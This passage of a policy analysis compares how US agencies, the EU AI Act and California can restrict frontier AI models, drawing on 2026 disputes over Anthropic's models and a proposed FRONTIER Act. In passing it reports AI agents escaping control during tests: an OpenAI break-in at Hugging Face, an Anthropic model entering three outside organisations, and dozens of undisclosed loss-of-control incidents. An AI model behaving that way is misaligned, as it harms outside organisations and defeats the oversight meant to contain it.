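Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are not subject to sections 551, 553 to 559, or 701 to 706 of the code's title on administrative procedure. These sections include all three provisions listed above. The department therefore has no APA duty to state grounds or give notice before it suspends a licence, and a company can't use the APA to have a court review the department's letter for arbitrariness.

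The exemption has two exceptions, both about penalties. Anthropic would have had a right to notice and a formal hearing if the department had tried to fine it for disobeying the letter, but it had no such right when the letter took its newest product off the market.

Before the department refuses a licence, its regulations require it to give the applicant the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Anthropic could have received reasons if the department had moved to refuse it a licence, but not for the order that made a licence necessary.

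A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers that Congress gave the department. The constitutional argument would have been uncertain in June. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and *Hodel* would support immediate action if the danger was real. But the order also cut off foreign nationals inside the United States and, in practice, American customers. Urgency might excuse giving no notice on the first day, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding written reasons two weeks later.

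The argument about the department's powers looks stronger, because people who use Fable don't receive a copy of the model. They send a request over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied on these opinions and that they are still on the department's website. The House also passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power.

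The department also has some arguments. Access lets foreign companies distil some of a model's ability into their own models. Rozenshtein also thinks that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But that argument would support controlling those answers better than banning every foreign user. The military-intelligence rule also covers only listed countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to someone in Canada.

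Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the company's claim that the order exceeded the export-control, emergency-powers and administrative-procedure statutes. The order was withdrawn a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do. But Lutnick had also relied on a separate power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and Kessler's defence left open the four House members' question of whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process for that power.

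### The supply-chain designation

The second case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for most purposes but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without those restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

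Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received Hegseth's letters on 4 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

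Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They require different things:

| | Section 3252 (Pentagon procurement) | Section 4713 (Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company beforehand | None | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, the information behind it |
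| The company's right to answer | None in the statute | 30 days to submit information and argument |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, with the scope of the exclusion |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The same |
| Urgent cases | No special rule, since the company has no right to notice | The agency can act first, but must give notice and consider the answer as soon as practicable |
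| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days of the notice |

The 2018 law, as written, gives a company much better protection, but Anthropic still did not get a hearing before Hegseth acted. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation three months later, in early June, and Anthropic complained that it should have heard about this sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

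### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The August decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), applied section 3252 and also covered the social media orders, which the appeals court in Washington did not have to review under the 2018 law.

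Lin compared the Pentagon's reasons with the evidence. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But neither side disputed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It can only supply a new version, which the Pentagon tests before use. Michael still warned of a shutdown in a court declaration on 17 March, but his declaration a week later dealt only with the risk from updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that many other software suppliers could try the same thing.

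She also found serious gaps in the procedure. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any such measure. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering, wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

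The timing made the government's reasons look invented. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government was really punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment.

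Congress wrote section 3252 with foreign saboteurs in mind and gave companies no right to advance notice. But Lin held that obeying the statute did not satisfy due process. The Constitution protected Anthropic because the designation had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work. The government had shown no urgency, and an earlier exchange could have cleared up its misunderstanding about the technology.

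Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. It remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Why it lost in the appeals court

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case was pending, but it sped up the hearing. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude's continued use created a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

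Part of the difference probably comes from the statutes. Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an "adversary" likely to commit sabotage, but the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, so the government had less to prove about motive. The appeals case also concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain, where a buyer has good reason to want suppliers it trusts. It did not concern a ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, which the government had conceded in California that no statute authorised.

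But the courts also disagreed about how closely to examine the government's reasons. Both considered what appears to be the same memo by an under secretary. The majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, while Lin asked what made Anthropic more likely than any other supplier to sabotage its models. Lin's question seems the better one, but a court that defers heavily to the government on security doesn't have to ask it.

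The result is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August ruling on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that ruling nine days later and saw no principled difference between the two kinds of designation.

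On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

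The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Time, secrets and lawsuits

A requirement to give reasons could delay a restriction until after an attack. Advance notice could also lead attackers to rush to use a jailbreak before the shutdown if news of it leaked. *Hodel* already allows the government to act first in such a case, and an official who has evidence can write a page about it quickly. If Sacks's account is right, the administration had time in June to ask Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable, so it had time to put the problem in writing.

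Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a public description of a jailbreak can serve as instructions, and evidence about a foreign threat may expose an informant. But a developer has to know about a jailbreak to block it, and officials can describe it in confidence. *Ralls* requires the government to hand over its unclassified evidence, but not its classified evidence. In the California case, the government later filed its whole record on the public docket, so secrecy was not the obstacle. Anthropic also had a top-secret facility clearance, so officials could probably have shown some of its staff classified material. A new developer without cleared staff would be in a weaker position.

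Written reasons also give a company's lawyers something to attack, and an official who fears a lawsuit may pad the file or hesitate to act against a real danger. But withholding reasons did not prevent lawsuits in 2026. Anthropic sued five days after it received the Pentagon's letters, and Legion sued 11 days after Lutnick's. In California, the thin record became part of the case against the government.

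A court can enforce a requirement to give reasons and still leave an urgent restriction in force for a while, so a dangerous model need not return to the market when the government loses such a case. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit found a procedural violation but left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected the error. Lin set aside Anthropic's designation because she also found it wrong in substance, and because the government had shown no harm from the five months her earlier order had blocked it.

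### Reasons that nobody tests

Section 3252 required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but he could formally meet this requirement by copying the statute's words into a letter. Congress was supposed to receive a discussion of the alternatives and could have noticed that it was missing, but no committee asked for more information. The problem became known only because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its record.

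The export-control letter received even less scrutiny. Lutnick asserted a risk of diversion, and because of the APA exemption he did not have to defend the evidence under the ordinary standard. Kessler later told Congress that an evaluation existed. That may well be true, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else could tell from his assurance whether the evaluation supported a worldwide ban.

Courts are also slow at this kind of checking. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's case as urgent but did not rule until 25 September, 205 days after the company received the Pentagon's letters. The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, so the ruling would have come too late to help a supplier with no other court order protecting it. The developer can check technical claims much faster. If Michael had sent Anthropic his memo before Hegseth acted, the company could have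 explained in an afternoon that it had no access to deployed models.

An early exchange like that helps only if the authority must give specific facts, because a developer can't rebut a bare statement that its model is a risk. The standard for restricting a model matters just as much. If a statute lets an official restrict a model because its developer could influence how it behaves, the official can give a truthful, detailed reason for restricting any model, since every developer can influence how its model behaves.

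## How the European Union and California restrict a model

The US government restricted Anthropic's models under laws written for exports and procurement. The EU has rules written for restricting AI models, and Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act let the European Commission take a general-purpose model off the market. California's SB 53 gives no official that power, so the state has to persuade a judge to order the restriction.

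### The EU's steps, from an alert to a recall

1. **Alert (Article 90).** The Act's scientific panel can warn the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It must describe the facts and its reasons. The provider has no right to answer yet.
2. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.
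3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It may do so to check compliance, if the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A demand for access must give reasons.
4. **Dialogue and commitments (Article 93).** The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission asks for measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
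5. **Request for measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission doesn't have to take all these steps. It can act without an alert, investigate a systemic risk without first requesting documents, and skip the dialogue. Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses, so in practice the request is an order.

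The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the Commission can ask for mitigation only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Restricting or withdrawing a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every measure. On a literal reading, the harshest measure is therefore the easiest to justify. A court would probably correct this by applying the EU's general principle of proportionality, which would require the Commission to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

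The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand the same access that the provider's employees have, including access to the weights. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which tests the officials ran and train the model to pass them. The provider may object in writing to an expert it considers biased. If the provider later breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

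### Reasons and a hearing in EU law

Article 94 takes its protections from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on product safety checks. Article 18 requires any measure to state its exact grounds. The authority must tell the company without delay about the measure and how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard.

The authority may act before hearing the company if the measure is urgently needed to protect health, safety or another public interest, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June named a risk of diversion but gave no facts to support it, so it would probably have failed the "exact grounds" requirement even in an emergency.

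Two other sources of law support Article 18. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure against them, the right to see their file, and the right to be given reasons for the decision. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires legal acts to state their reasons. Because both rank above ordinary legislation, EU lawmakers couldn't exempt the AI Office from them the way Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

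The procedure for fines is more generous to the provider. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted evidence if they promise not to share it with their client. This is a sensible way to handle secret evidence, but the right of access doesn't cover the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel. It is also strange that a company gets at least 21 days to contest a fine but may get only ten working days to contest the withdrawal of its main product.

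A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure. The measure stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. EU judges usually leave technical judgements to the Commission, but they check the procedure closely. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty. The Commission refused because it thought European firms made an equivalent. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid because the Commission had relied on experts who lacked the necessary knowledge, hadn't heard the university, and had given inadequate reasons. An AI Office that ordered a withdrawal on the advice of people who couldn't test the model would be open to the same objections.

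### What the AI Office has done since August

So far the AI Office has publicly used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

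The Commission has also threatened to go further. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The most serious cases concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

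Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. Both companies sell models in the EU, which helps the Commission's case, but the exemption gives them a serious defence.

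This is a slow start for a power meant partly for emergencies, which the EU can also be late to learn about. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An open letter described by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, and to follow its information requests by evaluating models and, if necessary, removing them from the market.

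### California has to go to court

If a large frontier developer violates SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The penalty comes after the violation and does not take the model off the market.

SB 53 mentions injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only for whistleblowers. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that employees can seek injunctions and legal fees. A judge can therefore order a company to stop punishing an engineer who warned about a dangerous model, but the law doesn't expressly let the judge stop the model.

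The attorney general can probably get an injunction under laws other than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts stop them. Courts treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice, so a developer's failure to follow its SB 53 framework should qualify. The attorney general can also ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to public health or safety.

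On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. That makes sense, because most of SB 53's incident categories require an injury, and nobody was hurt.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI,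 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

The suit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in, partly because gathering evidence took time. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge may eventually order the company to change how it tests models, but the case is little evidence yet of how fast a court would act against a product that people are using.

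An older case suggests that California can win a far-reaching order against a technology company, but that a company with good lawyers can delay it for months. In May 2020 the state sued to make Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as employees. It won a preliminary injunction in August, but an appeals court paused it ten days later. The injunction never took effect, because voters changed the law in November.

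### A released model helps make a pathogen

Suppose that on a Monday, university researchers find a way around the filter of a model released in both the European Union and California, and the model gives them correct, expert help with making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt. The developer earns $2 billion a year, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and offers the model only online. It says its own tests don't confirm the finding, and it keeps selling the model.

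In Europe, the researchers use the complaint channel. The AI Office can repeat their requests on the public version of the model that afternoon, without a formal evaluation. The Commission then has two ways to act before hearing the developer:

- It can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, including a ban on making the model available. It needs an urgent risk of serious damage to health, for example, and a *prima facie* breach of the Act, meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken it.
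- It can ask the developer to withdraw the model under Article 93 and rely on the exception for urgency. This doesn't require a breach.

Interim measures are legally less secure than a request under Article 93, although they look like the obvious choice. They are harder to justify against a developer that tested carefully and met an unforeseeable attack, because it may not have broken Article 55. The AI Act also has no article on interim measures for general-purpose models. The Commission created this power in a regulation about the procedure for evaluations and fines, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. And the Act's list of conduct that can lead to a fine includes refusing an Article 93 request but not disobeying an interim measure. The Commission would therefore be safer citing both powers in the same decision.

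In California, the developer may not have to report the finding, because nobody has been hurt. If the attorney general learns of it, the fastest option is to sue and request a temporary restraining order, which halts an activity until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. The state normally has to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before the first hearing, so if it gave notice on Tuesday morning, a judge could rule on Wednesday.

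| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The Commission | A judge, if the attorney general sues |
| Earliest lawful order | The law sets no minimum; perhaps Tuesday | About Wednesday |
| What the government must show | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, and too urgent for a prior hearing; for interim measures, also an apparent breach | A likely violation or nuisance, and harm that can't wait |
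| Reasons owed | The exact grounds, in the decision | The claims and sworn evidence that the state files in court |
| When the developer is heard | As soon as possible after the order | Briefly before the order, then more fully, normally within 15 days |
| Without the urgency procedure | At least ten working days to answer, so an order about 15 days after notice | Probably months |

On paper, California is only about a day slower, but the hard part is persuading a judge by Wednesday. If the developer's framework promised to withhold the model until its filter blocked 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter clearly blocks fewer, the state has a simple case. If the developer kept every promise, the state has to argue that offering the model is an unfair practice or a public nuisance. No court has settled that question for an AI model, so a cautious judge might refuse or limit the order even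 if everyone agreed that the model was dangerous.

The EU's law fits this emergency much better because the Commission doesn't have to prove wrongdoing to ask for a withdrawal. It can also ask for a narrower restriction, such as switching off the model's answers about virology until the developer repairs the filter. That would leave most customers unaffected, whereas Lutnick's order led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone. But the Commission has never used these powers against a model, and its officials took three weeks to send their first questionnaires, so they might not manage a withdrawal in a day. If they act too hastily and make a mistake, the developer has to comply until the Commission reviews the decision or a court suspends it.

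California better protects developers from politically motivated restrictions. An independent judge sees the evidence before the model goes off the market, and the developer can respond to it, even if it has only a day to prepare. An attorney general who wanted to punish a company for its politics would have to invent a case that could survive this hearing. The drawback is that a model may stay on sale when the evidence against it is good but the legal theory is new.

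Neither system could do much if the developer had published the weights. The Commission could order a recall and a judge could forbid further distribution, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

If the developer had kept the model in-house, California might have more power than the EU to restrict it. The EU's power to restrict or withdraw models covers those on the market, and the developer could argue that the research exemption shields it from the rest of the Act. Nuisance law doesn't require a sale. Bonta's suit concerns models that OpenAI was still testing, and if he wins, a California judge could order a company to contain a model it has never released.

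## Emergency orders that must state their reasons

The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a power much like the European Commission's. Section 8 of the July 2026 text would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to give written reasons, let the developer contest them, and justify the restriction again every 90 days.

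The power applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and covers training and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could therefore stop a lab with no revenue from running a dangerous model in-house, even though the bill doesn't require that lab to write a safety framework. The power would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The definitions and deadlines here come from the July text. The revision Trahan summarised in November would keep a power to block dangerous models, but it may change the details.

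### What an order must contain

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", and it lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a full finding and lasts 90 days. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, every order must:

- name the developer and the models;
- describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk;
- set out the restrictions and a timeline for complying;
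- give the criteria for lifting the order;
- describe a repair, if one would remove the danger.

A provisional order must also state its preliminary basis. A final order must include the facts behind the finding and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published test methods relevant to the danger, officials must use them on the model before making the finding, and must attach the results.

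The Secretary can restrict a model only for certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing, instead of shutting it down entirely. An order could, for instance, bar a developer from letting its model write exploit code until the model's filter blocks 99% of a specified set of requests. The developer would then know what to fix and when the restriction had to end. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June would have fallen well short of this standard, because it gave a legal ground but no facts.

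The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but doesn't need that official's agreement. This is a weak check, especially since the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the only basis for the office is one line in the bill's definitions, which also gives the Secretary that power.

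An order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could escape the order by changing a few weights. But this rule also covers a version that the developer has retrained to remove the fault, so the developer could not release that version until the Secretary lifted the order. An order could avoid this by exempting any version that passes a stated test.

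The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them.

### The timetable

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the fault. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, which is day 0 in the table below. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The order lapses seven days after that decision or on day 45, whichever comes first.

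| | Hearing requested on day 1 | Hearing requested on day 10 | No hearing requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision due by | Day 31 | Day 40 | – |
| Earliest final order | When the Secretary decides | When the Secretary decides | Day 11 |
| Provisional order lapses by | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| A final order issued on the last possible day lapses on | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

The deadlines are largely self-enforcing, so a developer doesn't have to sue to get its model back when an official is slow. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, which requires a provisional order still in force, or another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

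The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A restriction could therefore last for years if the danger continued.

A developer can also apply at any time for the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary must lift it if the order's criteria are met or the danger has passed. The Secretary must answer in writing, with reasons, within 14 days, so a developer that applies on day 1 gets an answer by day 15, sooner than it would get a hearing. If the Secretary refuses, a later application needs new facts to get proper consideration, and a successful repair should count as a new fact.

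### The hearing and the courts

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it.

The developer gets any technical assessment and all the information the Secretary relied on. That is more than the Constitution requires, since under *Ralls* the government may withhold classified evidence. The bill makes no exception for classified information, so a Secretary might leave good intelligence out of a case rather than show it to a company. A better compromise would be to show it only to the developer's lawyers and experts who have security clearances, similar to the EU's rule for fines.

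The developer can't get ordinary court review until there is a final order. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the bill gives it no deadline for ruling. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The developer can't ignore the order and argue later that it was invalid, because a court that enforces a final order may not re-examine it. The penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience can lead to prison.

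This leaves a large gap in judicial review. If the Secretary never issues a final order, a developer can lose its main product for up to 45 days without any court reviewing the evidence. A Secretary with a weak case therefore has an incentive to let the provisional order expire instead of issuing a final one.

The bill does let courts hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That wording less clearly covers a claim that a particular order denied a developer due process. A court might hear such a claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be explicit to bar constitutional claims.

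Congress would see more than the courts. Within three days of any order, the Secretary must send four committees the order, its basis, any technical assessment, and the explanation required when the developer had no notice. The public would see less. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders, so a provisional order that lapsed might never become public.

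### Section 8 and the shutdown of June 2026

Suppose section 8 had been law in June and Lutnick had used it against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect on 12 June, and he withdrew it 18 days later, on 30 June.

| Date | Step under section 8 |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order, its basis, the criteria for lifting it and any possible repair |
| 15 June | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
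| 22 June | Last day to request a hearing |
| 27 June | Answer due, if Anthropic had applied on 13 June to have the order lifted |
| 30 June | Actual end of the shutdown |
| 13 July | Hearing decision due, if Anthropic had requested one on 13 June |
| 20 July | Provisional order lapses, on the same assumption |

The shutdown would have ended 13 days before the hearing decision was due and before ordinary court review was likely to open. Anthropic could have given up its hearing to allow a final order from 23 June. But it could not have made Lutnick issue one, and he would have had little reason to invite a lawsuit.

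Most of the benefit would therefore have come from the paperwork. Anthropic would have had a written description of the jailbreak and the required repair on the first day. Officials and the company later disagreed about whether the government had asked for a repair before it acted, and a written notice would probably have settled that. Lutnick would also have had to publish his reasons for lifting the order, and other developers would have learned from them.

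These protections apply only if the government has to use section 8. The sponsors tried to ensure this, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the section the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 would bind even the President. An order that bypassed it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

But the clause covers only actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated ground was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A government lawyer would argue that this is a different ground, so the government could still use export controls without a hearing or an expiry date. Anthropic would answer that officials were really worried about a cyber weapon, as David Sacks later said publicly.

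Either side could win. Courts usually judge an agency by the grounds it gave, which would favour the government. But they can also reject a false reason, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with an earlier Commerce Secretary's contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The company would need evidence that the reason was false, and it might not have that evidence while the model is offline.

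The clause also gives officials an incentive to claim a smaller danger under export law, because they can then skip the finding, hearing and time limit required when they claim that a model threatens a catastrophe. A safer clause would cover any federal restriction based on what a frontier model can do or who might misuse it, with listed exceptions for matters such as sanctions on named people and the government's own purchasing.

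### A present risk is not an imminent catastrophe

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A present risk of catastrophe therefore meets the trigger for an emergency order, even if no catastrophe is about to happen.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a court would call this risk material. The risk is present from the day of release, so the Secretary could suspend the model at any time, even if nothing had changed. A Secretary who disliked OpenAI could begin a case for suspension with the company's own "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

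US mining law has a better definition. The statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel* defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can abate it. An AI statute could likewise allow emergency orders only when a catastrophe is substantially likely to occur before the developer can repair the model. That would reserve the power for emergencies and make officials find out how long a repair would take. Slower dangers would need a separate power to order repairs, which the July bill doesn't clearly provide.

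### When officials can skip the assessment or the notice

The technical assessment is the part of section 8 most likely to catch a factual mistake, but it is compulsory only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who publishes none avoids extra work before each final order and avoids giving the developer's lawyers something to check.

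It would be enough to require an assessment for every order. Requiring a published method every time would go too far, because the next danger may be one nobody knows how to test for. Where no published method fits, officials would have to describe what they did in enough detail for the developer to repeat it. In the case of Fable 5, that would have let both sides run the same requests on the same models.

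The notice requirement has a similar weakness. The Secretary can skip notice by deciding that the danger is too imminent, and must put the basis for that decision in writing. But no ordinary court can review the decision while the order is provisional, so the official who benefits from the exception decides whether it applies. The Secretary's order could last for 45 days, while a federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without notice can normally keep it in force for only 14 days before an extension or a hearing.

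Even when notice is compulsory, the bill sets no minimum period. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply in June. A Secretary could give 90 minutes' notice under section 8 and claim to have met the requirement. The article also quotes an anonymous White House official who said the government acted "after begging them for hours to work with us". If that account is accurate, officials had time to send a page of facts.

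Within a few days, a judge could review the decision to skip notice, while the order stayed in force. The judge would only have to decide whether the Secretary's written explanation showed that there was no time to ask the developer first, not whether the model was dangerous. An order that failed this test could continue for a short fixed period while the developer responded.

### The case for speed

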